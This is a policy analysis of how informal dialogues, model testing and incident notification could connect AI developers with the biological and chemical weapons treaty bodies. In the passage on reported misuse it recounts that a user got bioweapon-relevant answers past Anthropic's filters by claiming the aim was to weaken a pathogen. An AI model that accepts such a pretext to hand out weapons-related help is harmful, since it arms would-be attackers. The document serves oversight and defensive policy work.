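Debating the nuclear principle can also use up the limited time diplomats have for AI. A small delegation that has voted on human control over nuclear weapons may feel it has dealt with AI and WMD, even though the vote did not address chemical and biological misuse. Linking the subjects more closely could even make progress on biology harder, because it would bring in the dispute between countries that have nuclear weapons and those that want them eliminated. The Assembly has so far adopted its resolution on keeping WMD from terrorists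 without a vote.

On balance, human control over nuclear launch is worth pursuing for its own sake, because a false alarm could kill millions of people, and it may make the United States and China more willing to discuss other dangers. It is a poor model for rules on chemical and biological misuse, because those rules need to involve the companies that build and test AI models, while the nine nuclear-armed governments could keep their promises about nuclear launch without involving those companies.

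## What informal meetings between AI developers and disarmament experts achieve

Rules on chemical and biological misuse need to involve AI companies, but many diplomatic meetings exclude them. R. David Edelman, a former American official, explained in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that when UN officials call a process "intergovernmental", they generally mean that companies and civil society are not invited. Organizers of unofficial meetings can invite anyone. One common form is the Track II dialogue, where experts from different countries meet, sometimes joined by officials in a private capacity. Concordia AI counts 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*.

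These meetings have produced joint statements, a shared glossary and a useful rehearsal for a BWC scientific panel. The idea most likely to have passed from one of them into an official text concerns nuclear launch, but governments may have had that idea first.

### Meetings about biological misuse

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's AIxBio Global Forum comes closest to bringing AI developers and biosecurity experts together. Its first meeting, held online in April 2024, drew more than 25 people, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria, NTI reported. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, working groups on biological design tools and on assessing risks each prepare material for the full forum to discuss.

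In 2025 the forum produced NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Nigerian virologist Oyewale Tomori and a researcher at Anthropic. They warned that within a few years AI might help someone design a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. NTI then took the statement to diplomats at a 90-minute side event during that year's BWC working group, according to NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025). This is a clear example of people taking knowledge from one field to another, although the statement itself does not mention the BWC.

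The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for leading AI scientists. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University started them in 2023. The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the meeting's statement.

The scientists wanted the leading AI countries to test whether models help experts as well as beginners. They also proposed levels of oversight like those for biological laboratories, with authorities getting early access to the riskiest models "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". These proposals are more specific than anything the AI summits have adopted on biology. But the scientists did not suggest a role for the BWC or its members' meetings.

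Two dialogues between American and Chinese experts have also dealt with biology. In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) made seven requests in their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. They asked governments to take part in joint assessments of risks from AI and biology and to make DNA manufacturers check their orders and customers. Like most US–China proposals, the statement covers misuse by non-state actors but not government weapons programs.

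INHR, whose delegation brought Anthropic to the BWC, runs the other, larger dialogue with CNAS. The participants come from 13 countries, including Russia. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, from INHR and CNAS, makes 20 proposals. One is for each government to name an agency as its official technical contact on AI and biology, which would help delegates who now depend on personal connections. Another is for testers to use safe substitutes when a laboratory test of a dangerous design could mean creating the real thing.

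### The Trieste rehearsal

*Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, a report by the InterAcademy Partnership, describes a trial of the "hybrid" model, one option for the BWC's proposed scientific mechanism. In this model, a large body open to experts from every member state would gather information on a subject, and a smaller group would then study it. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, ran the trial with the US National Academies and chose AI as the test question.

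The first stage was an online meeting in November 2023, which narrowed the questions. For the second, on 27–28 February 2024, the organizers invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, and 20 observers to join online. The participants came from all five UN regional groups. The vice-chairs were from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland and the United States. One of the rapporteurs was a scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and the science adviser was an American from a government laboratory, although their governments are often on opposite sides at the BWC.

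After three briefings, the participants split into two groups that answered the same four questions. The questions were how AI could help and harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help and harm security. Everyone then reviewed a draft report.

The participants thought AI-assisted protein design was immediately relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention, because tools for designing drugs might also design toxins. They suggested that a temporary working group of biologists and AI specialists could study the risk. They also noted that AI produces only digital designs, and that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

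They saw AI-generated disinformation, such as research papers with false data, as a tangible threat to biosecurity. They also worried that excitement about AI could distract governments from older biological threats, which might be easier for attackers to use.

The participants concluded both that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and that it could widen it. The report explains that the first discussion had considered access to AI tools but not the cost of running them. A real advisory body could easily make the same mistake if it had no members from countries that struggle with those costs.

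The experts in Trieste listed as a limitation that protein design tools did not scale up to whole viruses or microbes. Two years later, the scientists in London wrote that AI models had already generated new, viable organisms. This change illustrates why the Trieste participants wanted AI to be reviewed continuously, perhaps as a standing agenda item.

The organizers chose not to seek recommendations, but the report contains many mild suggestions, including one for a primer on AI for BWC members. Participants accepted the report as an accurate record and informally endorsed it. The InterAcademy Partnership judged that the exercise had successfully simulated how to convene an advisory body and how it would deliberate.

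The exercise still left out the hardest parts of running a real panel. People can agree on a record of different views much more easily than on advice to governments. The organizers picked the participants, whereas BWC members would argue over who sits on a real panel. The report does not list any of the officers or presenters as working for a frontier AI developer, so the exercise could not show how a panel would get information from one.

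### Asilomar and Geneva

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Californian research center, brought AI developers to a meeting of more than 100 people at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of early genetic engineering. Participants came from frontier AI laboratories, American national laboratories, several foreign ministries and universities, and UNIDIR's director gave the keynote speech, according to the center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026).

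In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that much of the practical danger from AI and weapons lies between two extremes, human extinction and a terrorist building a bomb in a cave. For example, AI could help a technically advanced country overcome an obstacle to building nuclear weapons. They want developers, governments and weapons experts to discuss such risks before a product is in wide use. The organizers think most discussion concentrates on the two extremes.

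In June the organizers published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). The most useful is that civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI system that supports nuclear decisions. Such an audit might have caught the shared error in the hypothetical false alarm. Another is that developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase. None of the seven deals with chemical weapons.

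The conference secretariat adopted these principles based on the discussions, so they are not an agreement among the participants. Shaw and colleagues report that several governments and leading AI companies have endorsed the need for further meetings, but this endorsement commits them to very little.

UNIDIR's conference on AI, security and ethics is closer to official diplomacy. It took place in Geneva on 18–19 June 2026, directly after the governments' talks on military AI. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, diplomats from China, Russia, France, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea, and speakers from Microsoft, IBM and the defense companies Palantir and Helsing. At the 2025 conference, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, Gosia Loy, said that involving the technology community from the outset was "absolutely indispensable",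 according to UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025).

But the program has no session devoted to chemical or biological weapons and no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### Tracing an idea into an official text

The dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019 has the strongest claim to influence. It had held 11 rounds by January 2025. Early on, each side wrote memos about how AI systems can fail, so that neither could assume the other was ignorant of the dangers and use that as an excuse to cut corners. Later they discussed fictional crises, written to hide which country had caused the accident, and sometimes played them out in mixed teams. They also published a glossary in August 2024.

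Participants in these talks agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said they were proud that Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in November 2024. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the dialogue with laying the groundwork for that endorsement.

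The official record is less clear, because the United States, Britain and France had already promised human control of nuclear weapons in 2022. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) cited press reports that the two presidents might make a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, a year before they did so, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China to make such a pledge. Kahl had also been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, so the idea may have come into the dialogue from Washington. The talks probably helped by giving Chinese experts years to examine a principle that the American government already held, but nobody has shown that the presidents needed the talks to reach agreement.

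The General Assembly quoted the presidents' understanding in resolution 80/23. *China, US launch AI dialogue*, from AI Safety in China, reports that Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue, wants to extend the understanding to Britain, France and Russia and bring it into UN frameworks.

The influence of informal meetings between scientists is easier to trace in the Cold War. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash Conference proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Three months later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory. But the stations never became part of a treaty, because the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests.

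There is no similar visible link between informal meetings and official action on biological weapons. INHR and CNAS asked governments to consider a mechanism for scientific advice to the BWC, but members had been working on one since 2022. The London scientists called for mandatory checks on DNA orders, but wanted governments to build on existing national rules. In both cases the experts supported an idea that officials already had. Edelman said the Chinese were among those who had raised AI-assisted bioterrorism as a concern, but public accounts of the agenda for the official US–China dialogue in November 2026 did not mention it.

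### Who takes part, who pays and who has to act

Informal meetings depend on a few people, as does contact at the BWC. Nicole Wheeler, who gave a briefing in Trieste, and Maria Espona, who was a rapporteur there, both belong to NTI's forum and signed its statement. At least five of the 15 organizations that endorsed the INHR recommendations also have someone in the forum. Several statements calling for the same measure may therefore reflect the views of one circle of experts, and diplomats should not count them as separate evidence.

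Organizers can reply that familiarity is useful. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said private dinners and conversations between sessions had built trust that lasted through the pandemic, when the teams could meet only online. He later became head of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. A new group of strangers every year would make fewer such connections. But Shaw and colleagues accept that their own process must reach beyond people already convinced that AI will shape global security.

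Funding is a more serious concern when a company helps pay for discussions of its own responsibilities. UNIDIR held its 2025 conference as part of its roundtable with Microsoft (UNIDIR's *A landmark forum for AI governance in security and defence*), and a Microsoft employee spoke on the 2026 panel about how companies should put international norms into practice. Foundations have less to gain commercially, but they have causes to promote. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, is represented in NTI's forum and endorsed the INHR recommendations.

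Government money would create a different problem, since a dialogue funded by two rival governments would hardly be unofficial. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that private funding let the Brookings–Tsinghua talks run independently of official relations. The talks' glossary was a "modest contribution" of the kind that survives political disruption, and the two sides updated it in January 2026.

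Participation from developing countries varies between meetings. It was broad in Trieste and at UNIDIR's conference, where speakers came from Kenya, Nigeria, Jamaica and Pakistan, among other countries. But the leading frontier developers had little visible presence at either meeting. The Asilomar organizers, who did attract the developers, warned that a process shaped mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. NTI's forum has done best at including both developers and developing countries, with members from Google DeepMind as well as from Nigeria, India, Jordan and China, but it is small.

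No government or company has to act on what these meetings recommend. *Red Lines*, an appeal whose supporters include former OPCW head Ahmet Üzümcü, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. Governments had still not done so a few weeks before the deadline.

Edelman says that Track II exists to explore ideas, and that governments can take part because they can deny any connection with the result. Officials also have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so they need outsiders to do that work. The first official US–China talks on AI, in May 2024, support this point. Ryan Hass of Brookings called them "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

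Informal meetings can prepare proposals, but someone in government still has to use them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that no single American institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China on reducing risks, and that China has a similar problem. Experts who agree on a way to limit biological misuse may therefore have to persuade half a dozen agencies in each capital before either government can propose it to the other.

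## Proposals to connect model testing with the weapons treaty bodies

Government agencies have no established way to report to the BWC or the OPCW that a new AI model could help someone make a weapon, even if they all agree that it could. Researchers, companies and diplomats have proposed several ways to do this. Most proposals are short and few include a budget, but some could start without a new treaty because the BWC's rules and draft decisions allow for them.

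### Briefings, observers and liaison officers

Regular briefings by AI institutes would be the cheapest way to connect model testing with the treaty bodies. The BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025 would have the Implementation Support Unit collect views from technical experts in different regions and fields, and organize panel sessions on new science. The draft does not mention AI institutes, but its wording would allow the unit to invite them. The unit would have to work "within existing mandates and available resources", so the institutes would probably pay their own costs.

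In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson asked BWC members to make AI and the life sciences the first theme of their proposed scientific mechanism, so that they would not spend another year choosing a subject after creating it. Another panelist, Sana Zakaria, wanted the mechanism to publish its findings on AI design tools promptly, so that governments could spot gaps in their own laws and ask for help under Article X.

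The OPCW could move faster, because its Director-General set up the working group on AI without a vote and could presumably ask institute staff to brief the Scientific Advisory Board without one too.

Observer status would let model testers attend BWC meetings regularly. Bodies such as Interpol and the Red Cross have attended as an "observer agency" under Rule 44 of the BWC's rules of procedure, which does not let observers take part in decisions. The international network of AI institutes might qualify, although some members could object that it is a loose group of government offices rather than an organization. A government could avoid this objection by including a model tester in its own delegation.

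A single liaison officer at the BWC's support unit or the OPCW could do more between meetings. The officer would know the institutes' staff and could ask them what a new result meant. This would fit the approach Hanfling and Tewell recommend in their German Marshall Fund article, which is to bring technical experts into existing diplomatic work without building new institutions.

A liaison post would cost roughly one salary, but BWC members could object to the donor. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 the United States objected to letting anyone other than members pay into a planned fund for scientific cooperation. If members apply the same principle to the liaison post, a company or foundation could not pay for it.

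### A shared definition of a dangerous capability

Geoffrey Otim, a third panelist in the UNIDIR document, proposed a safety framework for AI tools used in biological design, aligned with the BWC. It would cover:

- common safety filters
- levels of access that depend on risk
- "red-zone definitions" of what a tool must not do
- guidelines on developers' responsibilities
- expectations for audits

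Otim also wanted poorer regions to get access to protected versions of useful tools. That would help win votes from governments that suspect safety rules are an excuse to keep technology from them. The proposal does not include a cost estimate or details of who would carry out the audits.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, suggests that the OPCW and a UN working group on biological risks could help develop common tests. At the Paris summit in 2025, NTI and RAND had already brought together the AI institutes, developers and biosecurity experts who would write such tests, to work towards a shared understanding of unacceptable biological thresholds.

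One difficulty is that model tests can leave out attacks that the treaties cover. The Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues covered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The BWC and the CWC set no minimum, so a toxin made to kill three people is still a banned weapon. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that AI risk assessments often concentrate on disasters such as pandemics and overlook the spread of chemical weapons and toxins. Treaty experts could correct this by asking testers to report on smaller attacks as well.

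Companies also word their thresholds loosely. Stelling and colleagues quote one developer's threshold as help for "an individual with only introductory biology experience", and score it at 10 per cent for numerical precision. Gupta and colleagues offer a better starting point, because they decide separately who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and steps a test covers, and how large an improvement must be to matter. BWC and OPCW experts are well qualified to choose the weapons and steps, while AI testers know more about measuring improvement.

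### Reports of serious incidents

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats incident reporting as something governments can set up before the conditional AI treaty it recommends. The recommendations from the INHR/CNAS dialogue call for governments to regularly share information about biological threats involving AI, mainly to support counterterrorism. Each government would name an agency to deal with other governments and an official contact to connect its own security, health and AI bodies. INHR's experts did not propose sending the information to the BWC or the OPCW.

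According to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, in September 2026 Anthropic documented for the first time misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google reported a user who had tried to write a guide to developing such a weapon. To judge intent, Anthropic looked at technical signs, such as whether the work involved a pathogen with pandemic potential, and at the user's country, institution and attempts at concealment. In one case Anthropic's filters let the answers through because the work had legitimate uses and the user said the aim was to weaken a pathogen.

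A treaty body that received such reports from several companies might notice that the same person had tried three different models. It would also receive guesses about people's intentions, and some would be wrong.

The CWC offers the easier legal route because every member already has a national authority that deals with the OPCW. A company could report to that authority, which could pass the information on. The BWC's procedures suit disputes between governments. Members can consult one another under Article V or complain to the Security Council, but neither is a sensible way to report a lone user without government backing. BWC members would have to agree on a new procedure or send notices voluntarily.

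### Confidential channels like the OPCW's

Chemical companies have let international inspectors into their plants for almost three decades, partly because the CWC has a detailed annex on confidential information. OPCW staff may see only what they need for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes over leaks. An AI developer could use similar rules to give a few cleared specialists more detail than it publishes.

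Two features of the OPCW's system would need to change. First, members routinely receive one another's declarations under the annex to judge whether everyone is complying, but nobody would want detailed weapons test results to go to 193 governments. Second, the annex says that the OPCW is not liable if an employee leaks a secret, which would worry a company whose safeguards could fail if outsiders learned how they worked. The channel would also be voluntary unless members agreed otherwise, because the CWC requires declarations about chemicals and plants, not AI models.

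*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a new international agency based on model evaluations. Critics say governments do not yet agree enough about the danger to create one. The paper argues in response that independent tests would produce the evidence governments need to agree. This is a good argument for testing, but national institutes that share results could produce the evidence at much lower cost than a new agency.

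### Model tests as confidence-building measures

Each year BWC members are supposed to exchange reports known as confidence-building measures. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* lists forms for laboratories, biodefense programs, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past weapons programs and vaccine plants. None of them is about AI. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, the most substantial revision took place at the Third Review Conference in 1991.

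The BWC Working Group's draft would start a review of the forms at the 2027 conference and repeat it once in each five-year cycle. Members could then add a form on model testing. A government might use it to state whether its developers must test for biological and chemical risks, how many models they tested that year, and whether any crossed a threshold. Governments could already report some of this, since a law on model testing arguably belongs on the existing form for legislation.

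The form on biodefense may be even more useful. A government could use it to describe how researchers in its biodefense laboratories use AI, which tests of commercial models don't reveal. The government could lie or leave things out, but its neighbors would at least have a statement to compare with other information.

Fujimoto and Benz explain that confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits, which suits a field that has no agreed limits. The draft also includes a platform for voluntary openness measures, which willing governments would pay for. NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* recommends measures of this kind that go further than self-reporting but stop short of full verification. Nelson suggested one such measure, in which governments would use AI, public information and trade data to look for a simulated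 violation.

A new form would still face political obstacles in the BWC. In August 2026 Russia wanted the review to consider its own proposal on military laboratories abroad, CBW Events reported. Russia has long accused the United States of illegal work in such laboratories, so the two proposals could easily block each other. The many members who don't fill in the current forms probably wouldn't fill in an AI form either.

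### Dario Amodei's three proposals

The most prominent proposal came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Xinhua reported that he suggested three areas for cooperation:

- narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems, so that governments can assess what frontier models can do and check that others are keeping their commitments
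- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of AI incidents that matter to global security

In the reported accounts, Amodei did not say who would run the tests, receive the notices or pay, and he did not mention the BWC or the OPCW. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reported him saying that Anthropic already tests every model for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and publishes its risk reports. A common standard might therefore cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that tests little. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in the United States that June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance, a complaint diplomats can also expect to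 hear.

The ban is the easiest part to support but would add the least. Because the BWC focuses on intent, an approach *The INTENT Framework* defends, it already covers weapons that governments develop with AI, and Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw such work by terrorists. A new ban could bind the few countries outside the BWC, including Israel, if they accepted it. It could also get governments to discuss AI and biology together, which the Security Council has barely done.

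A separate ban on using AI to make biological weapons could also lead someone to argue that this was legal before, or that the next new technology needs its own ban. BWC members could avoid this by stating at the 2027 review conference that Article I covers weapons developed with AI. Earlier conferences have affirmed that the article covers new science, so the statement would require consensus but not a new treaty.

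A ban would add more if it required governments to regulate people who have no hostile intent, for example by making developers test models for biological risk before release. But then it would no longer be the narrow agreement that all countries can support, and the United States would probably object to it as global governance.

Amodei's other two proposals address the larger gap, which is that governments do not know what models can do. The proposals would still not show whether a government was complying with the ban, because testers who examine a company's model cannot see what a military laboratory does with its own copy.

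### One finding, followed step by step

Suppose a company in California is about to release a new model. The company asks 40 beginners to attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of making a biological weapon. Nine of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 who have only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance, but specialists who put questions to the model find some of its answers worryingly good. The company concludes that it cannot rule out the model substantially helping beginners.

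Today, the news would travel roughly like this:

| Recipient | Must the company tell them? | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety officials | Yes, under its own framework | Everything |
| American and British AI institutes | Only if an agreement says so | Detailed results, and perhaps access to the model |
| California | Yes | A summary of the risk assessment, which the company publishes with the model |
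| The EU's AI Office | Yes, if the company sells the model there and follows the code of practice | A longer report on risks and safeguards |
| The State Department's arms-control staff | No | Whatever another agency passes on |
| The BWC support unit and the OPCW | No | The public summary |

The company would probably add filters before release, which is the most important step for safety. But no one listed in the table has a duty to inform the BWC or the OPCW. A delegate in Geneva might learn months later, from a sentence in a long public document, that the company "could not rule out" a danger.

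The American rules Anthropic wants would improve the upper half of the table, but the arms-control staff and the treaty bodies would still be at the bottom, with no right to be told. Quartz (2026) reported that developers would have to test their models, publish summaries and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review the findings, with fines linked to their global revenue. Anthropic's text would leave state laws like California's in place unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures Anthropic proposes.

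A notification system like Amodei's, combined with the contact agencies that INHR recommends, would change this. The company tells the American institute, which repeats the most important tests within ten days and cannot rule out the danger either. The American contact agency then sends a one-page notice to its counterparts abroad and to the BWC's support unit. The notice gives the model's name and release date, a warning that beginners may get substantial help with biology, and a general description of the safeguards. It leaves out the tasks and the model's answers.

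Other governments would then have a few weeks to prepare. They could ask DNA manufacturers and cloud laboratories to check their customers more carefully, and ask the company which version it planned to sell in their country. But if the system covered only incidents, the US government might never send the notice, because nobody has misused the model and no safeguard has failed. For weapons risks, the rules would have to cover worrying test results as well as incidents.

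The BWC's proposed scientific mechanism is a slower route. The institute briefs the mechanism's experts in a closed session, and they compare the result with those for other models. They might also ask something the company had not considered, such as whether the model helps with crop diseases. Their annual report might appear nine months after the original finding, when the company has already replaced the model.

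This would be too late for a warning, but it would help small delegations understand the next notice. It could also show a government a gap in its laws. The mechanism could advise members but could not require anything of the company. In August 2026 some delegations also wanted only the five-yearly review conferences to consider the mechanism's reports, so members might not formally discuss the finding for years.

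Neither treaty body deals with radiological weapons, so neither would have received a report of the radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues confirmed, even though it influenced Amazon's decisions on safeguards and release. A good notification system would also have to send such findings to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries protect radioactive material.

### Hazardous results and classified baselines

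A full test report can help an attacker, because it may show which questions produced useful answers and where beginners went wrong. Testers can instead share their judgment without the evidence. A standard form could give the type of weapon, the kind of user, the comparison group, the overall result and the name of whoever checked it. Using safe substitutes in laboratory tests, as the INHR/CNAS recommendations propose, would also make the tests themselves less dangerous.

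An attacker can learn which model to try even from a published judgment that gives no details. The company could limit this risk by informing governments privately before release and publishing the result only once the safeguards are working.

Delegates would still have to trust the company's judgment. Two institutes could repeat the test and each state whether it agreed, so that nobody had to rely on the company alone. An American and a British institute would do little to reassure Russia. A Chinese and a British institute would convince more people, but each would have to share dangerous material with a rival. This is the hardest of the problems, and none of the proposals solves it.

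Classified baselines raise a similar difficulty. If a government specialist compares a model's answer with secret knowledge from an old weapons program, saying that the answer was right would confirm the secret. The institute could run one test against public information and report it fully, and run a separate classified test and report only whether it changed the overall judgment. Other countries could examine at least the public test.

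### Trade secrets and suspicious governments

Trade secrets need not stop a company from reporting that its model may help beginners, because it can do so without revealing its training data, code or weights. More detailed checks would need safeguards for confidential information, a problem that weapons researchers are also working on in biology. Lopez Conte describes VERIBIO, a project at two Hamburg universities to monitor industrial processes without exposing confidential details. Its software looks for changes in a bacterial strain's "fingerprint", which could mean that someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. A developer could similarly give testers a digital fingerprint of its model so that they could later confirm that it had released the version they examined.

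Some calls for openness go too far when applied to biology. After the attack on Hugging Face, Clément Delangue suggested to the Security Council that companies might have to share full records of what their AI agents had done, according to Xinhua. Such records help defenders repair software, but a full record of someone getting biological advice from a model could expose the developer's safeguards and give the same advice to anyone who reads it.

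Governments might misuse the information as well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the BWC, that Russia has accused the United States, and that Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation. A notice sent to every member could therefore reach a government with a secret weapons program. It could also encourage false suspicions. Nathan Paxton of NTI argues that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. China might read an American report about a capable model as a sign of what American laboratories could do with it.

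Ambiguous evidence has led to violence before. James Lewis recalled in his CEPA essay that the United States mistakenly bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons.

The best reply is to separate two kinds of information. Every member could receive the same short judgment about a model, which would give a weapons program little it could not learn by using the model. Names, locations and conversations would go only to the police or intelligence services of the countries concerned. This would also protect innocent researchers whose questions looked suspicious. It would not stop a government from using a notice to support an accusation, but governments already make such accusations without notices.

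### Downloadable models and thresholds that age

Notification works best when a company still controls its model. The *International AI Safety Report* warned that if someone announces a dangerous capability in a tool that is already public, there may be little anyone can do. Developers of downloadable models would have to test and notify before release, and INHR also wants governments to consider when to limit access to such models.

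A late notice would still have some value. Governments could tighten checks on DNA orders, laboratories and controlled materials, which an attacker needs regardless of which model gave the advice. They could also give scientists fewer reasons to want unrestricted copies of models. Nelson proposed that BWC members count cloud computing and secure access to models as assistance under Article X. A laboratory in a poorer country could then use a powerful model without the developer releasing the weights. Nelson did not say who would pay for the computing.

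Thresholds also go out of date quickly, and Lewis doubted that anyone could yet write lasting ones. A test that was difficult in January may be easy for every leading model by autumn. The comparison group changes too, because beginners who have "only the internet" now find AI answers in their search results.

Negotiators can avoid much of this by agreeing on which weapons and steps matter, what counts as a beginner and what a report must contain, instead of setting a score limit. Experts could then update the tests every year, while keeping one fixed baseline so that slow progress stays visible. A definition of a beginner that BWC members adopted in 2027 could last until the 2032 review conference, whereas a numerical limit might be out of date almost immediately.
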